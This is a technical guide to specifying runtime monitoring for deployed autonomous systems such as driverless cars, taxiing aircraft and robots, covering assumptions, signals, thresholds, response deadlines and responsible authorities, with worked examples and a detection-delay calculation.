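# Monitoring deployed autonomous systems: how to specify assumptions, thresholds, response deadlines and responsible authorities

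## What a monitoring specification contains

A monitoring specification is a written entry describing how to check one assumption about an autonomous system while the system is in service. Developers release a driverless car, a warehouse robot or a self-taxiing aircraft based on many such assumptions, such as that the camera is still calibrated, that the roads resemble the ones in the tests, and that the software on board is the version the engineers checked. Any of these can become false during operation. Each entry names a signal to watch, a reading that counts as failure, a response with a time limit, and someone with the authority to resolve the matter afterwards.

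Monitoring is becoming a legal duty for road vehicles. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, manufacturers will have to supply evidence that a system "poses no unreasonable risk" and monitor its performance continuously. Officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

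### Why a tested system can outrun its tests

Many autonomous systems contain a learned controller, meaning a component trained from data that chooses or strongly shapes the system's actions. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes an aircraft that follows the runway centreline on its own while taxiing. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers by that estimate. Training produced the rule that the network uses to turn images into a position, so engineers cannot confirm that the rule is correct by reading it. Instead, they test the system and infer from the results how it will behave in operation.

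That reasoning goes into a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the UL 4600 safety standard for autonomous products, defines a safety case in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) gives part of a safety case for a self-driving car, in which test results support the claim that the car detects objects well enough. The results support this claim only if the test cases cover the conditions in which the car will drive and the test vehicle resembles the one on the road.

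Those conditions make up the operational design domain, which covers factors such as the places, speeds, weather and lighting in which the developers intend the system to work. The domain can be narrow. One scenario for the taxiing aircraft covers a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility, without crosswind, at 25 knots. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a label such as "indoor operation" far too broad. It argues that the boundary should cover tools, payloads, types of object and how close people may come, because validating a robot with one gripper does not validate it with another.

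A pass in testing therefore supports a claim about one configuration in one set of conditions. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy separate assumptions that were wrong from the start, which only operation reveals, from assumptions that were right at release but became false after a change, such as a software update, a replacement sensor or an unfamiliar environment. Yang and colleagues add new users and new procedures to these changes, and they point out that a claim can stop being valid without any obvious failure. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that information about uncertainty can get lost at each boundary between sensing, planning and physical action, so a system can misbehave even if its learned model has strong benchmark results.

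Operators can also gradually move a system outside the conditions it was tested in, which Denney and Pai call practical drift, a term from aviation. Suppose an airport wants to handle more aircraft per hour, so the operator lets the aircraft stray slightly further from the centreline before the safeguards cut in. Nothing bad happens, so the operator loosens a second safeguard. The safety margin has shrunk, even though no incidents have been recorded. Denney and Pai compare this to driving above the speed limit with the flow of traffic, which is not always unsafe but is generally riskier.

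A runtime monitor checks a condition while the system operates and reports when the condition fails. Zheng and colleagues recommend using a monitor to check the learned controller and a switch to hand control to a simpler, verified controller when the monitor detects a violation. The simpler controller provides the fallback, which is the more restricted behaviour the system uses when normal operation is no longer justified. Monitors need not be electronic, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy include bug reports and camera maintenance records among theirs.

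### The five fields

The format followed here comes from section 7.2 of the survey by Yang and colleagues, published in July 2026. For each monitored condition, they write, the specification should state:

1. the assumption or constraint under watch;
2. the signal that bears on it, and how often that signal updates;
3. the threshold, which is the value or decision rule at which the assumption no longer counts as valid;
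4. the required response and its deadline, the latest time by which the response must have taken effect;
5. the resolving authority, which is the mechanism, person or organisation responsible for confirming or resolving the event.

The survey's main reason for the list is that detecting an anomaly achieves nothing if the response comes when it is too late to intervene safely. The survey gives no method for filling in the fields, no completed entry, and no evaluation of whether specifications in this form catch trouble that other forms miss, so for now the list is just a sensible checklist.

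The five fields also leave out what happens when the monitor itself fails. The same passage warns that monitors can fail through stale data, wrong thresholds, interrupted services or a flood of alerts, and says developers must specify what happens then. The natural place to do so is the response field, with a rule that silence from the monitor counts as a violation.

### Three earlier formats

The best-known way of specifying monitoring from before 2026 is the safety performance indicator (SPI) of UL 4600, a metric compared with a threshold to support or falsify a stated claim in a safety case. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, insist that an SPI include the metric, the threshold and the claim. A camera's 1 per cent miss rate is not an SPI by itself, because whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the other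 sensors catch. A claim is false if its metric fails to meet the threshold, but Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, note that it can also be false when the threshold is met.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, at the University of York, search the safety case for ways operation could undermine it and specify a monitor, criteria and a trigger for each. In one entry, the monitor is the number of pedestrians the fleet fails to detect, the criterion is misses per 1,000 miles, and the trigger is a rate more than 10 per cent above the rate in testing. Denney and Pai, at NASA's Ames Research Center, combine a metric and a threshold with an exposure, the amount of operation over which events are counted. In their example, a taxiing aircraft may run off the side of the runway at most once in a million taxi operations.

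| Field | UL 4600 indicator | York format | NASA format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Claim | No column; each row starts from evidence against the safety case | No part of its own; the indicator links to the safety case |
| Signal and update rate | Metric; no update rate | Monitor and criteria; no update rate | Metric and exposure; no update rate |
| Threshold | Threshold | Trigger | Threshold |
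| Response and deadline | None | None | None |
| Resolving authority | None | None | None |

The last two rows are empty, although the papers that propose these formats do discuss what follows an alarm. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call for a responsible organisation and list possible actions, from lowering a speed limit to grounding a fleet, in their discussion of operation after release, but their table has no column for either. Ratiu and colleagues include responsibilities and timely analysis in the argument that surrounds the indicators, and they make the time allowed for a response depend on the size of the fleet and how far the risk has risen. Denney and Pai say only that putting their framework into practice will require careful thought about the roles of the different parties.

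The omission is understandable, because all three formats are meant to reveal that a safety case has gone wrong, and an organisation often has days or weeks to repair one. Koopman and Kane state that an indicator is not quite a safety monitor, since many violations call for no action that an individual vehicle could take. The omission becomes a problem when engineers use such a format for a condition that can injure someone within seconds.

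Other industries do record response times and responsibilities alongside each threshold. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* describes process-plant alarm records that list each alarm's setpoint, the action expected of the operator and the time the operator has to respond. EPA Victoria's *Preparing a risk management and monitoring program* (2026) includes a worked example with a table that also shows which member of staff must act. In the example, a factory discharges treated water into a creek. If the water's pH falls to between 5 and 6, the site environmental officer checks the reading against a backup sensor, and the quality officer must be told within 24 hours. If it falls below 5, the environmental officer starts chemical dosing immediately, with the aim of returning the pH to between 5 and 6 within 12 hours. However, the regulator lists the naming of a responsible person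 only as something a programme "may" include.

The newer list, from Yang and colleagues, is weaker in one respect because it has no field for exposure. A count of events can't be interpreted without knowing the exposure, so an entry that relies on a count has to give it alongside the signal.

### One vague entry, rewritten

The example below is a version of the instruction "alert if model confidence is low" for the taxiing aircraft. Its 2-metre limit and threshold come from *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), an earlier study of autonomous taxiing. The update rate, deadline and supervisor are invented for this example.

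| Field | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The aircraft is less than 2 metres from the runway centreline |
| Signal and update rate | Estimated probability that the true offset is 2 metres or more, ten times a second |
| Threshold | Probability of 0.3 or higher |
| Response and deadline | Stop steering by the camera network and brake; at rest within five seconds of the threshold crossing |
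| Resolving authority | The duty ground supervisor, who confirms the aircraft's position and alone may release it |

Writing down the assumption changes the subject of the entry from the network's confidence to the aircraft's position. The safety case depends only on the position, and a network can report high confidence in a wrong one. The 2020 study therefore took its signal from a separate probabilistic model, which estimates how likely it is that the aircraft has strayed too far. The update rate matters because an aircraft at 25 knots travels nearly 13 metres a second, so a reading that is one second old describes where the aircraft was nearly 13 metres earlier.

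A threshold of 0.3 gives people something specific to dispute, which the word "low" did not. It lets the aircraft keep rolling with a 29 per cent chance of being out of bounds, which a newcomer may well find alarming. The study's team chose the figure using the engineering judgement of industry partners, weighing the risk of runway overruns against the risk of stopping the aircraft too often. They describe their assumptions about the vehicle's behaviour as conservative, and a sceptic can now ask for those assumptions and test them.

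"Alert" was no better, because it didn't specify who would receive the alert or what that person would do. The rewritten response is to reach a minimal risk condition, the state that limits further harm once normal operation has to end. Here that is a standstill, provided no other aircraft is about to land on the same runway. Some machines need a different condition. For a robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object, Yang and colleagues note that an immediate stop can itself do harm and that a controlled retreat or safe unloading may be better.

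The last field names the supervisor. Without a name there, the aircraft sits on the runway while the control room and the maintenance crew each wait for the other. Yang and colleagues warn of this problem where control is shared and nobody has recorded who holds it. The field also prevents the software from moving the aircraft again when the probability falls back to 0.2 but nobody has found out why it rose.

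### Within one run and over many

The rewritten entry concerns a condition that can fail within a single run (one drive, flight or task). The failure can be detected during the run, but the time for detection and response is short. The detection delay, which is the interval between the assumption's failure and the alarm, takes up part of that time, and the response has to fit into the rest. Software usually has to act first, with people confirming afterwards.

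Other conditions cannot be detected from a single run. Koopman and Kane imagine a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. If a car has such an incident, nothing recorded on that car can show whether it is the one allowed or one of too many, so somebody has to look at the history of the whole fleet. Denney and Pai make the same distinction in aviation between assessing risk during a taxi operation and revising the risk assessment between operations, over the life of the system and possibly across many aircraft. For entries that depend on this longer history, the exposure matters more than the update rate, the deadline may run to days, and the resolving authority is usually an organisation with the power to restrict a fleet.

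The York table lists both sorts together, with no column to distinguish them. A lidar (a laser range sensor) that stops sending output is an immediate emergency for one car, while a rising rate of missed pedestrians emerges over thousands of miles. Two other entries, a camera last calibrated more than six months ago and an unapproved software version, belong to neither sort because a check before departure would find them.

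Failures can also be sudden or gradual. Yang and colleagues list signs of a shrinking margin. Some, such as repeated replanning or a weakening grip, can build up within one task, while others, such as more frequent human intervention, may take many tasks to notice. One assumption can therefore need two entries. The 0.3 rule stops one aircraft on one evening. If it stops aircraft on the same runway far more often this winter than in testing, the monitor is working as intended each time, but only someone who counts stops per thousand taxi operations will suspect that the network can no longer read the markings.

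## Finding the assumptions that need monitoring

An autonomous system depends on far more assumptions than anyone could monitor, so a team has to choose which ones to monitor. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy complain that engineers usually choose by judgement alone, or monitor whatever data the system already produces. With either approach, a team can't show that its list of monitors is sufficient. They propose deriving the list from the safety case instead, element by element.

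### Working through the safety argument

A safety case is roughly a tree, with a broad claim at the top, narrower claims supporting it, and evidence such as test reports at the bottom. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy add objections to the tree. A challenge claim is a statement that would undermine some element of the argument if it were true, and counter-evidence is whatever would show that it is true. If the challenge turns out to be valid, the element it targets counts as defeated. Before release all the challenges are hypothetical, and the engineers' job is to imagine them:

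1. Take one element of the argument, such as a claim or a test report.
2. Ask what foreseeable event in operation would defeat it, and write the answer as a challenge claim.
3. Name the counter-evidence that would show the event had happened.
4. Define a monitor that would reveal the counter-evidence, the criteria for judging what the monitor reports, and the trigger at which a report counts as counter-evidence.

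Their example is the argument that a driverless car's object detector meets its safety requirement. The argument rests partly on test results, which count only if the test cases and the test vehicle were representative. It also rests on how the developers built the detector, including a design review that found no hazardous errors.

The claim that the test vehicle resembled the cars on the road would fail if someone fitted those cars with a new sensor or processor, because the test results would then describe a different machine. A vehicle change report would be evidence against the claim. The monitor is therefore a record of physical changes to the cars, the criterion is whether a change may affect the software's performance, and the trigger is notice of a modification.

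Repeating this for other elements and related parts of the wider safety case gives a table of nine rows. Six appear here, with the assumption behind each put into plain words.

| Assumption | Monitor and criteria | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector performs as well as it did in testing | Missed pedestrians across the fleet per 1,000 miles | Rate exceeds the test rate by 10% |
| The test cases cover the driving conditions | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the test distribution |
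| The detector's design has no hazardous errors | Software errors that come to light in operation | Notice of an error in object detection |
| The cars run the software that the developers approved | Software version | Unapproved version running |
| The camera is in calibration | Time since last calibration | More than six months |
| The camera drifts no faster than its designers expected | Rate of drift in the images | Rate exceeds the design assumption |

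The other three rows cover the change reports, incident reports from operators, and a lidar that stops sending output.

The trigger is set 10 per cent above the miss rate found in testing because the tests can stop predicting how the car performs on the road before the detector breaches the requirement. Suppose the requirement in the example allowed 10 misses per 1,000 miles and the tests showed 5. The trigger would then be 5.5, although telling 5.5 from 5 takes a lot of driving. At that point the car is still good enough, but the tests no longer predict its performance, and other claims may rest on the same tests.

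The calibration row is cruder because a camera can go out of alignment the day after a technician adjusts it, and the six-month rule would not reveal this until the next service. The row on measured drift addresses this weakness but requires a way to measure drift.

### What happens after a trigger

A trigger starts an impact assessment but does not prove that the car is unsafe. The responsible organisation first works out which claims are now in doubt. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want it to review at least every branch of the argument that refers to the trigger.

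If the fleet fails to detect too many pedestrians, there are several possible explanations. The test and design evidence may have been misleading. The roads may differ from those the developers expected, in which case the image monitor should be checked too. Another subsystem may be performing badly, or the trigger may have been wrong and there is no fault. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only the cars in one region. Excessive camera drift requires a different search, because several subsystems may use the same camera and claims about it may appear in distant branches of the argument.

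The team then asks whether it can rebut the counter-evidence. For the missed pedestrians, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest the team might argue that other means of detection are compensating and no significant incidents have occurred, or that the misses happened in a single case, in unusual conditions unlikely to recur. For camera drift, the team might show that the performance of the systems using the camera has barely changed, or that the car can recalibrate itself more often without troubling its user.

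Both rebuttals for the missed pedestrians deserve suspicion. If the lidar is making up for the camera, the safety case now depends more heavily on the lidar, and that dependence needs its own entry. The claim that conditions were unusual amounts to a prediction that they will rarely recur, which a team under pressure to keep its cars running will be inclined to accept. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy require the team to document each rebuttal and suggest adding it to the safety argument, so that a later reviewer can at least notice if similar events have repeatedly been called unusual.

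If no rebuttal holds, the operator has to restrict the cars, for instance by keeping them out of a particular environment until engineers have found and fixed the cause. In the meantime, the safety case has to include the new limits at its top level, and monitoring continues.

### Making a broad assumption observable

Some assumptions are too broad to monitor directly. For a learned controller, the most important of these is that the test data represent operation. The York table replaces this assumption with properties of camera images. More generally, engineers can list the differences between testing and operation that could change the system's performance, then identify a measurable quantity for each difference and the range of values that the tests covered.

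Several sources suggest where to begin. *Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, gives the example of a visual sensor that needs a minimum level of light. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) points to time of day, weather and vehicle speed, which all affect how well a car perceives its surroundings. The table below is an invented breakdown for the pedestrian detector.

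| Narrower assumption | How to observe it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Light is within the tested range | Brightness of camera images | Continuously |
| Speed is within the tested range | Wheel sensors | Continuously |
| The camera is the model used in the tests | Maintenance record | At each change of parts |
| Pedestrians look and move like those in the test data | People review a sample of recordings | Every few months |

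The last column uses a distinction from *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026). Some indicators update continuously, some update after an event such as a software release, and some are re-evaluated by people only occasionally. The paper puts judgements about whether data are representative in the last group. The breakdown moves part of that judgement into the car, where it can be made early enough to act on.

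Even so, the narrower assumptions can all hold while the broad one fails. The tests may have covered dusk, rain and 50 kilometres an hour separately but never together. The narrower assumptions may also leave out a difference that matters. The specification should therefore record the broad assumption and the parts of it that no entry covers.

The first row of the York table poses a similar difficulty, because a car has no record of a pedestrian it failed to detect unless something else reveals the miss. Schubert and colleagues state that the probability of a missed detection cannot be measured directly during operation. Safety engineers who want that number have to use substitutes proposed by experts on the detector, such as the disagreement between several neural networks processing the same scene. Herd and Heinemann could count missed traffic cones frame by frame because their simulator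 supplied the true position of every cone. A fleet that adopts the York row needs another way to find missed detections, such as a second sensor or people reviewing recordings.

### Assumptions, anomalies and safety properties

*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) also proposed deriving monitors from the safety case, fifteen years before the York method. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wanted separate monitors for assumptions, anomalies and safety properties, and used airliner incidents to show why one kind is not enough.

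Rushby's assumptions come from writing parts of the safety case as theorems of the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that the requirement R follows from the design S together with the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. The advantage is that a proof fails if it needs an assumption that nobody has written down. Each assumption on the list then becomes a candidate for monitoring. This gives the earliest warning, since a car can leave the tested range of light before it misses anyone. It also produces alarms that don't matter, because an assumption can fail at a moment when nothing depends on it. Rushby accepts that it may sometimes be enough to log the violation and wait for a clearer sign of trouble.

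Some assumptions cannot be monitored this way. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to essentially random inputs. The unit supplying its air and motion data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, and the restart procedure assumed that at most one would be faulty. Rushby concludes that monitoring that assumption directly would not have been feasible, since systems cannot always detect which of their components are faulty.

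An anomaly monitor compares the software's behaviour in operation with a record of normal behaviour, such as the sequences of steps the program followed in testing. It needs no list of assumptions, so it can expose the failure of one that nobody wrote down. Rushby wants the record to come from tests because a model built from the program's code would include any fault in the code as normal behaviour. The monitor cannot tell a fault from a harmless situation that the tests never covered, so the response to an alarm needs care. In 1997 the display system of an Airbus A300 treated a real roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second as implausible and reset itself, and the pilots lost their displays while trying to recover control of the aircraft.

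A safety-property monitor checks for the dangerous condition itself, whatever the cause. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks had plenty of fuel. The computer in charge was giving the right commands, but a known fault prevented them from reaching the pumps, and the backup did not take over because the computers had not both reported failure. The underlying mistake was in the requirements, so checking each computer against its low-level requirements would have found nothing wrong, but checking for a minimum amount of fuel in the tanks feeding the engines could have caught the problem.

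Rushby adds that such properties must be worded so that a violation occurs at a definite time. A monitor can detect when "the pumps activate at least once an hour" fails, but it can never show that "the pumps eventually move fuel" is false, because they might still do so later. However, safety properties give less warning than assumptions do, and engineers must have recognised the danger beforehand.

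Rushby's paper is a proposal, with no experiment to show how much each kind of monitor would catch, but it is still useful for checking a finished list. The York table includes assumptions, such as the camera's calibration, and its row on unfamiliar images describes something close to an anomaly monitor. A list of only assumptions would leave the system unprotected if an assumption missing from the list turned out to be false.

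### When nobody can observe the assumption

If an assumption has no direct signal and no adequate substitute, a team's best option is usually to restrict use so that the system no longer depends on it. Suppose engineers cannot tell whether their cars' detector misses people in dark clothing at night. If the cars run only in daylight, the safety case no longer has to cover night-time performance. It depends instead on the cars staying off the road after dark, which the team can check with a clock and a light sensor. The restriction does make the service less useful.

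If the restriction would be too burdensome, designers can instead make the system tolerate the failure, so that nobody has to detect the failed assumption itself. For the Boeing 777, Rushby suggests switching the autopilot to a different source of air data. Even a duplicate unit running the same software might have worked, because it probably would not have had the same two faulty accelerometers. Something must still trigger the switch, and a monitor on the aircraft's behaviour could do this, although a monitor on the accelerometers could not.

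The remaining option is to record the gap and decide whether to accept it. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) calls what remains "residual doubt" and considers it a normal part of engineering, provided that people consider it openly before deciding to deploy. In at least one project Diemert worked on, doubts raised this way delayed the deployment of a high-risk piece of infrastructure.

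*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and sets out 16 criteria for documenting challenges to a safety case. Under these criteria, a record includes the reason for dismissing a challenge, the conditions in which it applies, the risk that remains and the events that should reopen the question. In the night-driving example, one such event might be the first proposal to extend the service past sunset.

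Recording a gap is also the easiest option to abuse. In a construction-zone example, *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) leaves as a residual the doubt about whether a control model's test results were recorded accurately. Repeating the tests could presumably settle that doubt. A gap belongs on the record when observation is impossible or out of proportion to the risk, and the record should include which of these reasons applies.

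### What the argument leaves out

The York method finds challenges only to what a safety argument already contains, because engineers go through the argument's elements one by one. If nobody wrote down that at most one accelerometer would be faulty, engineers have no element to challenge. The part of the safety case that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use as their example has no claim about how quickly a detection reaches the brakes, so an engineer working only from that part would never specify a monitor for that delay. Rushby's theorems would help, but a proof about a learned detector needs a precise description of what the detector does, which engineers lack.

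Laxman and colleagues discuss the York method but prefer eliminative argumentation, in which reviewers raise doubts about a claim, its evidence, and the step from the evidence to the claim. Doubts about that step are the most helpful here, because they require reviewers to imagine that all the evidence is true and the claim is still false. In the construction-zone example, reviewers doubted whether the developers had identified every road situation. This led to an indicator that counts emergency manoeuvres begun when the system had not identified the situation it was in. The indicator gives the team some warning of situations missing from its list, but they leave the thresholds for all four of the paper's indicators as placeholders.

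Hazard analysis avoids the limit by starting from a harm, such as "the car hits a pedestrian", and working back through the ways it could happen, whether or not the safety case mentions them. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) describe a version with four steps: identify vulnerabilities, identify the existing controls and assumptions, develop indicators, and plan what to do. Schubert and colleagues describe a published method that traces hazards back to their causes and derives monitors for data, networks and functions. They suggest combining any top-down analysis with the knowledge of the people who built each function, because those people often know of undocumented assumptions.

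The choice of hazard analysis also affects which assumptions are found. Leveson (2015) argues in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* that most techniques concentrate on failing components, deal poorly with flawed software requirements, design errors and the part played by operators, and usually ignore management. Before the 1984 gas disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool was switched off. The threshold of the high-temperature alarm was then raised to match, so the plant lost its early warning. A list of component failures would not include the decision to raise the threshold, but a monitoring specification can cover it by requiring someone to review any threshold change.

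Leveson also warns against using estimates of likelihood to shorten the list. Boeing assumed that a battery problem on its 787 would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it occurred twice in the first 52,000. People tend to judge an event unlikely if they can't think of how it would happen, and they often stop searching after finding one cause. It is safer to rank assumptions by how much harm would follow if they were false and whether anything else would catch the failure.

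Outside suggestions can help reviewers find assumptions they missed. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies challenges that appeared in published safety cases, and reviewers can use it as a checklist. Diemert cites an experiment in which experts found about a quarter of the challenges proposed by generative AI useful. That rate is tolerable for brainstorming because people have to answer each challenge anyway and will discard the bad ones. None of these aids can show that a list is complete.

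Hawkins and Ryan Conmy left testing their method to later work, including case studies by independent engineers and observation of the resulting monitors in operation. No such evaluation appears to have followed. *A Dynamic Assurance Framework for an Autonomous Survey Drone* (Ryan Conmy et al., 2024) links a battery-charge monitor to a drone's safety case using the same kind of argument, but Ryan Conmy helped to devise the method. Laxman and colleagues are independent, but they chose a different technique and left field data to future work. A fair test would give the same safety case to several teams, some using the York method and some relying on judgement, and compare the assumptions they listed with what later went wrong in service.

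## Choosing the signal and its update rate

Each assumption on the team's list needs a signal. A direct measurement measures the assumed condition itself, as when a car's computer reads its own software version. A proxy is a different quantity that usually changes when the assumption fails. For example, *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) notes that the width of a robot's gripper and its motor current give indirect evidence that it is holding an object, but cannot confirm that the grip is stable.

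Monitoring learned perception depends heavily on proxies, since a car has no record of the pedestrians it misses. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four indirect ways to find such errors: comparing results with another sensor, checking them against background knowledge such as the laws of motion, looking for inconsistencies between successive results, and detecting unusual activity inside the network.

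Every proxy adds the assumption that it will change when the monitored assumption fails. Engineers who monitor a grip through motor current therefore need trials showing how often the current looked normal while the object was slipping. A proxy can still be better than an available direct measurement, which may change too late. For example, a car can measure the gap to the vehicle ahead, but once the gap is dangerously short, the car has little time left to brake.

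### Signals for learned controllers

| Signal | Assumption it bears on |
|---|---|
| Sensor health, such as calibration and the age of readings | The sensors work as they did in testing |
| Disagreement between sensors | Each sensor measures the scene correctly |
| Distance of inputs from the training data | Conditions resemble those in the training data |
| Spread of the model's outputs | The model's answer for this input is reliable |
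| Task progress | The system's actions are achieving the task |
| Safety-filter interventions | The controller stays clear of danger without help |
| Communication status | Messages arrive complete and on time |

**Sensor health** is easy to check, but a system can do the wrong thing while all its sensors are healthy. The *Physical AI* survey observes that a robot that grasps the wrong cup may trigger no health alarm.

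**Disagreement between sensors** shows that something is wrong but not what. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) gives three reasons a robot's camera and torque sensor might disagree while it lifts an object: a wrong estimate of the object's mass, a failed grasp or a faulty sensor. Sensors can also agree when both are wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that duplicate components may share software, calibration or a power supply, so one fault can make both wrong in the same way.

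**Distance from the training data** is usually measured between features, the internal quantities that a network computes from an image. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. A standard distance measure scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar classes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Monitoring a physical quantity such as brightness avoids this problem, but it detects changes only in the quantities that engineers thought to include.

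The **spread of the outputs** fails as a warning signal when a model is confidently wrong. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits, assigning each classification a probability of at least 0.95.

Many robot controllers produce a short sequence of movements at a time, called an action chunk, and a monitor can check whether successive chunks agree. The check takes little computation, since *ActProbe* (2026) obtains its signals from a single run of the model. However, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that some controllers' actions can vary greatly from one moment to the next, so disagreement need not indicate a fault. In simulated trials of a robot arm, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, found that average disagreement between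 chunks more than doubled when they moved the camera by 60 degrees. The signal could therefore help reveal a difficult condition, but for any one camera position it did not predict which trials a processing delay would make unsafe.

Monitoring **task progress** catches a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, which a consistency check would miss. But a lack of progress takes time to detect, and progress doesn't prove that the robot is safe, since it can put a bowl on a plate after knocking over everything nearby.

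**Safety-filter interventions** need the most care. A safety filter checks each command and replaces any that would lead to danger. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists frequent interventions among the signs of a shrinking margin, but the count also depends on how the filter works:

- Some designs leave the controller alone in more situations than others while keeping their own safety guarantee, as *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains.
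- A filter that acts only at the edge of the safe region can switch on and off rapidly if the controller keeps pushing towards that edge, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026). One approach to the edge may then count as dozens of interventions.
- A controller that trained with a filter may come to depend on it, a risk that *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) examines. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the filter stepped in on 80.6 per cent of steps for one version of a pendulum controller.

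A raw count therefore means little on its own. Engineers should group rapid switching into single episodes and compare the rate of episodes with the rate measured in testing for the same controller and filter. A low count is not reassuring if the filter relies on an out-of-date estimate of the robot's position.

**Communication status** reveals late or lost messages, but a message can arrive on time and be wrong.

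### Catching a fault near its source

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) shows why a team may need several of these signals for one hazard. The study simulated a car with automatic emergency braking that combines radar and camera readings to estimate the distance and relative speed of the object ahead. A controller uses these estimates to choose between partial and full braking.

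The team used hazard analysis to trace losses such as injury back to unsafe commands, like braking too late, and then to the possible causes of those commands. It sorted the causes by where they arise. Data monitors check the controllers' inputs and outputs, network monitors check how messages travel, and functional monitors check whether a controller behaves correctly.

In one simulation, a malicious device on the car's internal network delayed the distance and speed estimates sent to the braking controller. The network monitor checked that the time between successive packets stayed below a limit. The functional monitor checked that the car was slowing down whenever the time to collision was shorter than the time needed to stop. Both detected the problem, but the network monitor detected it much earlier, because the packets were late from the start of the attack and the functional check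 could fail only once the car was too close to stop comfortably. Gautham and colleagues do not report how much earlier.

In the other simulation, the braking controller applied the brakes, but a fault corrupted the status signal that should have reported this to the speed controller. The speed controller kept accelerating against the brakes, and the gap fell to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4 metres. Neither the network monitor nor the speed controller's own monitor detected the fault, because the network was working normally and the speed controller was responding correctly to the signal it received. Only a functional monitor at the braking controller, which compared the car's deceleration with the status signal, detected the fault, and it did so well before the gap became unsafe.

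Early monitors are therefore valuable but narrow, which supports Rushby's argument for also checking the dangerous condition itself. The evidence is modest because the team simulated only one system and injected faults of the kinds its monitors were designed to catch.

### The parts of detection delay

Cheng and colleagues use a driverless car to show why detection time matters. The car's perception module processes ten frames a second. When the module stops perceiving an object, the car brakes fully only after a monitor detects the error. If detection takes too long, the car will be too close to the object for even full braking to prevent a collision.

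They give no speeds or delays, so the figures below are invented to complete the example. The delay has four ingredients: the sampling period T, the number of consecutive bad readings n that the monitor requires, the age A of each reading when it reaches the monitor, and the monitor's computation time C. In the worst case, the error begins just after the camera has taken a frame. The first bad frame then comes a full period later and the nth comes n periods later, so the longest delay is

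D = nT + A + C

| Part | Value | Contribution to the longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling period and readings required | 100 ms, three readings | 300 ms |
| Age of the reading on arrival | 90 ms | 90 ms |
| Computation | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Total | | 400 ms |

At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 5.6 metres during a 400-millisecond delay. Acting on a single bad reading would cut the delay to 200 milliseconds, but the car might then brake every time the camera image flickers.

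The same formula gives the update rate. If the detection delay may be at most 300 milliseconds, and the reading's age and the computation take up 100, then 200 remain. Three readings have to fit into that time, so the camera needs to deliver one about every 67 milliseconds, or 15 frames a second. The 300-millisecond limit has to come from the full time budget, which also includes the response.

Running the monitor faster than the sensor does not help. A monitor that runs 100 times a second on a camera producing ten frames per second checks each frame ten times, and it could count three checks of one bad frame as three bad readings. The specification should therefore state how often new data arrive and require each counted reading to come from a different frame.

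The formula also assumes that each stage starts as soon as the previous one finishes. In much robot software, each stage runs on its own timer, so data can wait at every handover. For such a chain, *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (Teper, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses the sum of every stage's period and worst-case response time as an upper limit on the delay. The worst-case response time is the longest a stage can take to finish once it is due. Suppose the camera, detector and monitor each run every 100 milliseconds, with worst-case response times of 10, 80 and 10 milliseconds. The limit for a single bad reading is then 400 milliseconds instead of 200. Two more readings raise it to 600 milliseconds, by which time the car has travelled 8.3 metres.

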